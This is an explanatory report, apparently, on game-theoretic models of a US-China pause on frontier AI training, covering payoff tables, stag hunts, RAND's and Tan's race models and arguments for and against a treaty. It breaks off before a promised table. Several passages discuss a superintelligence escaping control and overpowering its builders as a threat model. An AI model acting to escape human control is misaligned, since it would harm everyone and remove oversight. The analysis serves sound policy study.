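# Pausing frontier AI training by international agreement: the incentives of the United States, China and smaller developers

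## The players, the choice they face and the games used to describe it

A pause on frontier AI training is a halt to the training of AI systems more capable than any that exist, either for a set time or until some condition is met. People who want a pause mostly fear that developers will build a system nobody can control, and that it would harm every country, no matter who built it. If one country stopped alone, its rivals could carry on, so proposals for a long halt usually take the form of an international agreement centred on the United States and China. But each of them might gain by racing (continuing frontier training at full speed) while the other holds back. Writers on the subject often describe this problem with simple models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

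### What a pause would stop

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through specialised chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. A pause on training would not stop developers from running finished models for users. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a pause in which both countries stop research that makes systems more capable, but keep existing systems in use and continue safety research.

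*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. This is stricter than a freeze at the present level. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could lawfully train its equal by the same methods. The draft makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

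A pause differs from a permanent ban in having a restart date or conditions for lifting it. Scher and colleagues would keep their halt for decades if necessary, but they list conditions for ending it, including a record of several years' success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project that Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of the top human experts, and restart in 2040. A government that expects training to resume will care throughout the pause about its position relative to its rivals at the restart.

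Pacing means developing more slowly than one could, without stopping. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, favours pacing and rejects a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and, in his view, safe development is possible. He proposes, among other measures, a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a markedly stronger model to help build the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate with China from there.

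Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how much time safety work needs. Lifland reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. If so, the United States could use its lead over China to proceed more cautiously and would need no agreement. Lifland thinks the work takes many years, far longer than the American lead.

### The players

The United States leads in frontier AI, with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

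China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens in China, which suggests that Beijing would have more companies to restrain than Washington. How far the Chinese developers trail the frontier depends on the test and the month. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Even at its release, K3 was significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

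China also makes the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, on average, since January 2026. A pause could stop new releases, but nobody can recall weights that people have already copied.

The smaller developers are all the other states, and their companies, that could train advanced systems or might later do so, such as France and its company Mistral. They matter because a pause between the two leaders would give them time to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next actor would probably do so within a couple of years.

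Most of the games below nevertheless have two players. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, defend this by noting that few places have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. They expect that adding players would narrow the conditions under which a pause is rational, so the two-player results are probably too optimistic.

Most proposals would limit computing power because inspectors can find it. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a concentrated supply chain. Algorithms are much harder to monitor, and they keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. A fixed ceiling on computing power therefore allows stronger models over time, so their draft also restricts some research.

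### Breaking a pause and staying out of one

A country defects when it agrees to a pause and then races anyway, openly or in secret. It free-rides when it stays outside the pause, or does less than its share, and still benefits from the safety provided by others' restraint. Defection and free-riding need different remedies, although people often call both cheating.

Scher and colleagues rely on verification to guard against secret defection. Members locate and count chips, inspectors monitor how the chips are used, and intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for whatever the inspectors miss. Verification helps little with a country that never signed and hides nothing. For non-members, the draft agreement uses export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, sanctions, and inducements such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Open defection by a member also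 calls for penalties, since everyone can already see it without verification. As a last resort, the draft would let members disrupt a dangerous project, whether or not its owner had joined.

### The running example

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because either friend would be worse off leaving alone. The theory identifies outcomes that would last once reached, but it does not predict which one the friends will reach.

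Gan gives each country the payoffs below for pausing or advancing. Gan builds them from the value of survival, the value of strategic control, the chance of catastrophe and the cost of development. They are illustrative and not based on measurements.

| A country's own choice | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 2.5 by pausing too and 3.2 by advancing alone, so advancing brings an extra 0.7. If China advances, the United States gets 0.6 by pausing alone and 1.0 by advancing too, so advancing brings an extra 0.4. The United States therefore does better by advancing, whatever China does. China's payoffs are the same, so it advances too. Each country gets 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused.

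This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. The only equilibrium is for both to race. If both are pausing, either country can raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by racing. If only one is pausing, it can raise its payoff from 0.6 to 1.0 by racing too.

A promise to pause doesn't change these payoffs, so diplomacy has to. Penalties could lower the 3.2 for advancing alone, as could inspections that make a secret advance not worth the risk, which is the approach Gan studies. Payments or shared benefits could raise the 2.5 for a mutual pause. Once the payoff from advancing alone is lower than the payoff from a mutual pause, the mutual pause becomes an equilibrium. The mutual race also remains an equilibrium, so even with a well-designed treaty, the countries would still have to move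 from racing to pausing.

Companies inside one country face a similar problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Their government, however, can change their payoffs by law. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). States have no such authority over them, so they must arrange the penalties and benefits among themselves.

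### When the payoffs fall in a different order

Which game the countries are in depends only on how each ranks the four possible outcomes, and that ranking depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance. Changing only the last two figures can produce three other games.

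| Game | Chance of catastrophe if one advances / if both do | Advance alone | Mutual pause | Mutual race | Pause alone | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20% / 40% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Mutual race |
| Stag hunt | 40% / 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Mutual pause; mutual race |
| Chicken | 20% / 60% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | One advances while the other pauses |
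| Harmony | 80% / 80% | 0.2 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Mutual pause |

In a stag hunt, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. The name comes from hunters who can bring down a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Here the game arises when one racing country is as dangerous as two. Advancing alone now brings 2.2, less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause, so neither side wants to break a pause that is holding. But a country that pauses alone gets 0.4, compared with 1.0 if it also advanced, so doubt about the other side can start a race. If a government puts the chance that its rival will pause at *q*, it expects 2.5*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) from pausing and 2.2*q* + 1.0(1 − *q*) from advancing. Pausing is better when *q* exceeds two thirds.

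In this game, diplomacy must assure each side that the other will cooperate. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence has this form, which they call a trust dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a treaty would strictly need no enforcement once each side was sure of the other, and that the hard part is verification. In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty would need both verification and penalties for violations.

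Chicken takes its name from two drivers who steer at each other to see who will swerve. Each country prefers to race if the other pauses and to pause if the other races, because a mutual race is now the worst outcome. A mutual pause is unstable, since either country can still raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by racing. In the stable outcomes, one country races and gets 3.2 while the other pauses and gets 0.6, so the two have to settle which one yields and what it gets in return. Until they do, each has a motive to convince the other that it will never stop, and if both succeed, they end up in a mutual race that neither wanted.

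Gan's paper considers a case with the far higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. In this case, the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart training in response to a rival's secret advance. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the rival. After about six months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough to make the threat credible, so the game can change during a pause.

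In Harmony, pausing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. A government with the beliefs in the last row would pause even if its rival did not, so diplomats would have little to do beyond sharing the evidence for those beliefs. In the basic model of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, this happens only when catastrophe is certain, but it also happens at lower probabilities of catastrophe if a system built by the loser of the race could cause one too. The same post describes the opposite case, Deadlock, in which both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause and so have nothing to negotiate.

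Researchers do not agree on a single game for AI, and the right one may vary with the question. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as Chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. The two countries may also rank the outcomes differently. Roussel and colleagues find conditions, which they label Subversion, in which the leading country pauses for fear of catastrophe while the trailing one races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Their other three "worlds" are closer to the games above. Pausing is best for both countries in Safe Harmony, Trust is a stag hunt, and a race is the only stable outcome in Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma. Because the United States is some months ahead of China, an agreement might have to give one side assurance and change the other's payoffs.

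## The view that racing is the best choice whatever the rival does

Many opponents of a pause argue that a country that stopped alone would give its rival the lead, and that an agreement to stop together would not hold. If both claims are true, the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a mutual pause cannot last unless something changes the payoffs.

Much of the policy debate concerns only the danger of stopping alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in October 2025 that a halt would slow innovation, strengthen bureaucracies and "hand an enormous advantage to China". *The Selfish Moratorium* quotes this line as typical of the case for racing. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, the think tank ITIF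 gave a similar warning in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026).

In Gan's table of payoffs, these critics are comparing the 0.6 a country gets by pausing alone with the 1.0 it gets if both advance. But a mutual pause can last in a stag hunt, even though a country there also does better to race if its rival races. To rule out an agreement, the critics need a reason why a country would race even if its rival had really stopped. Pethokoukis does reject an agreement too, and in a newsletter, *FP! Week In Review #41*, he treats the American-Chinese deal in the AI Futures Project's Plan A as an absurd premise. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Hunter Ash argue more fully that such a deal would fail.

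### Easy breakout and the missing second strike

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting military advantage to the Gulf War, in which a coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. The leader might find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. If AI systems improved themselves quickly, a lead of months might be enough.

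Aschenbrenner takes the dangers of AI seriously, but he calls a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that understands AI well enough to fear it will also understand what it would gain by reaching superintelligence first. Each side would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would fear that the other was about to, so he considers any arms control in the early phase of superintelligence "extremely unstable".

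He argues that the United States and its allies should build a large lead and use part of it for safety, for example by slowing down for six months at a critical moment. He considers a two-month lead too short for any such delay. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, a lead that would barely allow a six-month slowdown.

Aschenbrenner's case depends on a breakout being hidden or too fast for rivals to respond to. But he expects the largest training clusters to need about 100 gigawatts of power, which nobody could hide. A secret breakout would therefore have to rely on computers the country already had, or on better algorithms.

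Ash argued in 2026, in a passage that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, that AI also lacks what has kept nuclear weapons from being used. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and a country that suffers an attack can fire back, so each side expects to suffer if it strikes first. With a superintelligence that might escape control, Ash says, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." If one side secretly builds a system that obeys it, the other cannot start its own project in time to retaliate. Ash concludes that deterrence could work only if the chance of catastrophe were "well north of 50%".

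*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the worse a catastrophe would be, the less likely it has to be to make building alone worse than a mutual pause. Suppose a country gains *W* if it builds a superintelligence it can control and loses *D* if the system escapes, while a mutual pause leaves everything as it is. Building alone is then worse than a mutual pause once the chance of losing control exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 percent if losing control is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if losing control is nine times as bad.

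A government whose estimate is above this threshold would not want to cheat on a pause, even without the threat of retaliation. But a government with a lower estimate might want to cheat, and Ash is right that nobody could punish it after it had succeeded. Any penalty would have to come while the project was still under way.

### When racing dominates in RAND's model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) work out exactly when racing is best whatever the rival does. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries choose at the same time, and only once, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one of the two countries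 will build AGI.

The country that builds the technology first gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller payoff, *B*, from using it later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents the added risk of misuse, loss of control or war.

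The table uses illustrative values of *A* = 10 and *B* = 4.

| Outcome for one country | Expected payoff | *x* = 0.3, *c* = 1 | *x* = 0.3, *c* = 2 | *x* = 0, *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It accelerates alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 7.2 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Neither accelerates | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Only its rival accelerates | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 |

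With *x* = 0.3 and a shared cost of 1, a country gets 7.2 by accelerating and 7.0 by holding back if its rival holds back. If its rival accelerates, it gets 6.0 by accelerating and 4.8 by holding back. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. With a shared cost of 2, a country that accelerates alone gets only 6.2, so neither country wants to accelerate if the other holds back, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

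The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. The left side is the extra chance of coming first that a country gains by accelerating, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. Here that is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. Restraint is therefore stable if the shared cost, *c*, is greater than what acceleration adds to a country's expected winnings, even if it is less than the whole prize.

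This model compares fast development with slower development. A pause is a harder case, because a country that has stopped altogether will almost certainly lose to a rival that races, while one that merely slows down might still come first. Under a pause, *x* is therefore close to zero, as in the last column. The gain from accelerating rises from 1.2 to 3, and a shared cost of 2 no longer outweighs it. Two governments could have good reason to keep an agreement to slow down and still be tempted to break a pause.

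The model also gives restraint a value of 7 because one of the countries still gets AGI, by a safer route. A government that expected a pause to deprive it of useful technology for years would value the pause at less than 7, which would make racing even more tempting.

Abraham and colleagues list other assumptions that could affect the result, including that both governments see the same risks and rewards and that the latecomer never does better than the pioneer. They also assume that the governments play the game over many rounds, which can make restraint more likely.

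### Why the danger can drop out of the decision

When the rival accelerates, a country bears the shared cost whatever it does, so that cost makes no difference to its choice. In the middle columns of the table, the country gets 1.2 more by accelerating too, whether the shared cost is 1 or 2.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole theory of the race on this point. The country that deploys AGI first pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the country gains *V*. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs both countries *D*. Tan expects the other country to get almost nothing from a safe system, and it suffers the same catastrophe from an unsafe one. The payoffs, if the latecomer's share is zero, are:

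- deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/π. But deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π.

Suppose a country must invest 1 to race, the chance of safety is even, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 10. The country then races for any prize worth more than 2, even though it can expect to lose by deploying unless the prize is worth more than 12. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the break-even prize rises to 102, but the country still races for anything above 2. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* applies the same reasoning to Washington and Beijing, and says each is racing because it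 fears the other's victory more than an unsafe system.

Tan adds that a greater danger makes a country race harder if it believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. Suppose the catastrophe would be a loss of 10, and a country rates its own chance of building a safe system at 50 percent and its rival's at 40 percent. Beating the rival is then worth an extra 1 to it. That covers the whole investment, so the country would race for a prize of almost any size. If both countries think this way, each will believe it is racing to protect the world from the other.

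Tan's reasoning is sound for a country that cannot stop its rival, but it does little to show whether a pause could hold. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy, and says that the model describes a race already under way. An agreement is meant to keep both countries from deploying. If neither did, neither would suffer the catastrophe, so avoiding it would again be a reason to hold back.

The RAND model can cover the cases in between. If a government believes its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it does better to hold back when *q* × *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). With *x* = 0.3 and a shared cost *c* of 2, *q* must exceed 60 percent. In Tan's race *q* is zero, so holding back is not worthwhile however large the shared cost is.

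### More competitors and more information

In the RAND model, the shared cost is a fixed number. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models how competition itself produces the danger. Several teams try to build a powerful AI first. Each has a level of capability and chooses how much safety work to do, which slows it down. The chance of disaster depends on how much safety work the winner has done.

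Suppose that capability and safety each run from 0 to 1, and that every team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety can be no higher than the size of its lead, because the team behind it will give up safety altogether to catch up. With two teams and randomly drawn capabilities, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67 percent. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the chance is 50 percent. Teams are more careful in that case because they cannot tell how much safety they would have to give up to win.

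With five teams, the average lead shrinks to one sixth. The chance of disaster rises to 83 percent if the teams know one another's capabilities and 80 percent if they know none. These figures assume extreme hostility, and teams that could accept a rival's success would take more care.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a much larger chance of victory. They also refine the finding about information, concluding that knowing a rival's capability can raise or lower the danger. Rivals who learn that they are close have reason to cut corners, while a wide gap can make the contest less intense. Abraham and colleagues cite their paper among studies of how changes in incentives and information can promote cooperation. They also point out that Armstrong, Bostrom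 and Shulman do not explain why the teams invest in the race at all.

In both models a close race is more dangerous, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's wish for a large lead. But the models also give reason to think that two racing countries may create more danger than one, which can undermine the claim that racing is always best. Suppose that, in the RAND example with *x* = 0.3, the shared cost is 1 if one country accelerates and 2.5 if both do. If both accelerate, each gets 4.5, but a country that held back while its rival accelerated would get 4.8. The game is then Chicken, in which the best response to a racing rival is to hold back.

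### The argument from regret

Governments don't know the probabilities that these models require. The LessWrong post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that this uncertainty favours racing. According to the post, a secret project could look just like ordinary AI development or safety research until it succeeded, so no government could establish how likely its rival was to cheat. The post also argues that the prospect of future cooperation cannot restrain a country that could end the contest by winning it.

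The author uses minimax regret, a rule for choosing without probabilities. The regret of a choice is the difference between its outcome and that of the best choice in the same circumstances. The rule is to take the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. In the author's worst case for a country that pauses, a rival secretly reaches superintelligence and dominates it permanently. In the worst case for a country that cheats, others catch it and respond with sanctions or military strikes. The loss from being caught is limited and the value of winning is enormous, so the rule favours cheating.

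The list of things to regret leaves out a catastrophe caused by the country's own system. The table below includes it and uses illustrative values of 100 for victory, −100 for domination by a rival, −10 for being caught, −1,000 for a catastrophe and 0 for a mutual pause.

| Circumstances | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from racing | Regret of pausing | Regret of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival cheats; racing would have won safely | −100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
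| Rival pauses; racing would win safely | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Rival pauses; others catch the racing country | 0 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rival pauses; the racing country's system causes a catastrophe | 0 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Rival cheats and would cause a catastrophe; racing would have won safely | −1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the worst regret is 200 for pausing and 10 for racing, so the rule favours racing. The fourth row raises the worst regret of racing to 1,000, so the rule then favours pausing. The post assumes only that nobody can rule out secret cheating or its success, and by the same standard nobody can rule out a catastrophe.

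The fifth row makes the rule favour racing again. In it, the rival's system would be catastrophic and the country's own would be safe, so pausing could bring a regret of 1,100. The post's author does worry that the countries most likely to break a pause would be the most reckless. Once catastrophe is included, the argument for racing therefore holds only if a country thinks it might succeed safely where its rival would fail, which is the belief that drives Tan's countries to race harder. If the technology would be equally dangerous in anyone's hands, the fifth row is impossible and the rule favours a pause.

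Minimax regret also ignores how likely each row is. Its recommendation would be the same if the fifth row had one chance in a million and the fourth were almost certain. The author calls pausing "robustly dominated", but an option is dominated only if another is at least as good in all circumstances, and pausing is better in the third and fourth rows.

When a commenter raised the risk of catastrophe, the author accepted that winning the race would then be a gamble. But the author argued that verification would be no easier, because nobody could tell whether a rival was using its computers for safety research or for cheating. That is a reason to doubt that a pause could be policed, but it does not make racing the best choice against a rival that has really stopped.

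### How small the shared cost must be

Racing is the best choice whatever the rival does only if the shared harm from racing is small compared with the advantage of winning. In the RAND model, if a country that pauses alone is sure to lose, this harm, *c*, must be less than half the difference between winning and losing, *A* − *B*. The harm is roughly the chance of catastrophe that racing adds, multiplied by the damage a catastrophe would do. If the damage equals *A* − *B*, the added chance must be below 50 percent, which is close to Ash's figure. If the damage is ten times as large, the added chance must be below 5 percent.

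*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. A government that thought racing added 10 percentage points of danger could still regard racing as dominant, but only if it considered a catastrophe less than five times as bad as the difference between winning and losing. Aschenbrenner considers that difference very large because he fears that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that the benefit of winning might outweigh even the harm of extinction, because the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe, but doubts that real decision-makers reason this way. The models cannot show what the two governments believe about the value of winning or the danger of racing.

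Someone can accept that the shared cost is too large for racing to be the best choice whatever the rival does, and still oppose a pause because they think the rival will probably cheat. In the RAND example, if the shared cost is 4 and a country that pauses alone is sure to lose, a pause is worthwhile only if the government is more than 75 percent confident that its rival will keep to it.

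## The view that a pause can serve each state's own interest

Some supporters of a pause accept that governments are selfish, but argue that a selfish government would still prefer to stop if its rival stopped too. *The Selfish Moratorium* points out that a missile mainly harms the enemy, while a superintelligence that escaped control would also threaten the country that built it. If that danger is large enough, the United States and China are in a stag hunt, and a mutual pause can last once it has begun.

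### How the case for racing could defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to refute the case for racing while granting two of its assumptions: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Without the advantage, a country could accept coming second, and if governments didn't know about it, America's rivals would have no reason to race. They argue that if both assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous for the countries in it.

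A race to superintelligence risks war. Superintelligence would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it could defeat that power's nuclear deterrent, so China would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres. China might not attack if it did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race. The United States could try to hide the project, but that would be very hard at the necessary scale. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the United States had no lead to use for safety work. The United States also gains little by racing if China can steal the model's weights, and protecting them from theft would give China more reason to attack.

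Another danger is loss of control. A system able to overpower every army could also overpower the country that built it. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, and such rapid growth would leave little time to develop ways to control the system. Katzke and Futerman add that even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

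Governments might not give these dangers much weight. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race, but they are less sure that one would lead to a preventive attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The fear of concentrated power is probably the weakest restraint, because the leaders who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves.

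Rendall and colleagues also criticise Aschenbrenner's plan to build a large American lead and use part of it to work on safety. For the plan to work, China would have to tolerate the project until it was too late to stop it, and the American government would have to want to slow down once it was ahead. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

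Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a country that gets a payoff of 10 from a mutual pause, 2 from racing alone, 1 from a mutual race and 0 from pausing alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their argument requires this order.) With these payoffs, a government should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will also pause is greater than one in nine. They therefore think that verification could be far from perfect and that a treaty would need little enforcement.

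In a less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build one.

The argument's weak point is that a decisive military advantage makes winning more valuable as well as more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and say that a "non-negligible" chance of disaster is enough to make both countries prefer not to build. But that is true only if the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit of winning, so the argument needs numerical estimates of both.

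### How much danger is enough

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* offers the simplest test. A mutual pause is an equilibrium once the chance of losing control, *p*, exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad a catastrophe is. The post assumes that being dominated by the winner is as bad as winning is good. The table shows all four outcomes for *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, which give a threshold of 10 percent.

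| Outcome for one country | Expected payoff | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | −*pD* | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| It pauses alone | −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent and a stag hunt if it is 20 percent. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold between the two would be 1 percent.

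A country deciding whether to break a mutual pause is comparing the pause with a race it would run alone and so could not lose. The threshold therefore does not depend on how bad losing would be or on the odds of winning. The post uses this point against Hunter Ash, who argues for racing because he thinks losing would be terrible.

But Ash's fear still matters to a government that doubts its rival. With the payoffs in the table, pausing is the better choice only if the government's confidence that its rival will pause exceeds (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). If the chance of losing control is 12 percent, just above the threshold, the government needs to be 81 percent confident. At 20 percent it needs to be 44 percent confident, and at 30 percent, 26 percent. If being dominated were instead three times as bad as winning is good, the game at 20 percent would still be a stag hunt, but the government would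 need to be 62 percent confident rather than 44.

The test also assumes that a pause deprives neither country of any benefits and that racing alone carries no risk of war. If a pause deprived each country of benefits worth half of *W*, the threshold in the example would rise from 10 to 15 percent. If racing alone brought a 10 percent chance of a war five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would instead fall to 5 percent. A government that puts the chance of losing control at about 10 percent could therefore decide for or against a pause, depending on what benefits it expects to lose by pausing and how it expects its rival to react.

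### A model with a leader and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues let one country start ahead. Their model has two countries that each choose once, between racing and pausing. It measures payoffs on a scale where winning the race safely is worth 1. Four quantities decide what each country should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start. It is 0 when the countries are level.
- The winner's advantage, *w*, runs from 0 to 1. A country whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *w*, so at *w* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
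- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both countries. A cost of 2 means a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck affects the result. When it is low, the more capable country nearly always wins.

Drawing on surveys of AI researchers, Roussel and colleagues give a country that races and wins a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses and wins has no such risk, but pausing slows it down.

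In one example, two countries are equally matched, the winner gains 1, the uncertainty is 0.1, and both countries lose 2 if either loses control of its AI. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, but a win then carries a 15 percent chance of losing control. Its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or 0.45, slightly less than it would get by pausing. If its rival races, however, it gets 0.13 by racing too and −0.06 by pausing. This is a stag hunt, in which a country should pause only if it is at least 79 percent confident that its rival will.

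Each country has two thresholds. One is the cost above which it would answer a pause with a pause, and the other is the cost above which it would pause even though its rival was racing. In the formulas, *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), *B* is (1 − *s*)/σ, which measures how much speed a country gains by racing, and *r* is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice:

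- to answer a pause with a pause: *C* ≥ *w*(1 − e^(−*B*))*r*/(1 − *s*) − 1
- to answer a race with a pause: *C* ≥ *sw*(e^*B* − 1)*r*/(1 − *s*) − 1

The leader's chance of winning when both make the same choice is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). The table gives the thresholds for *w* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

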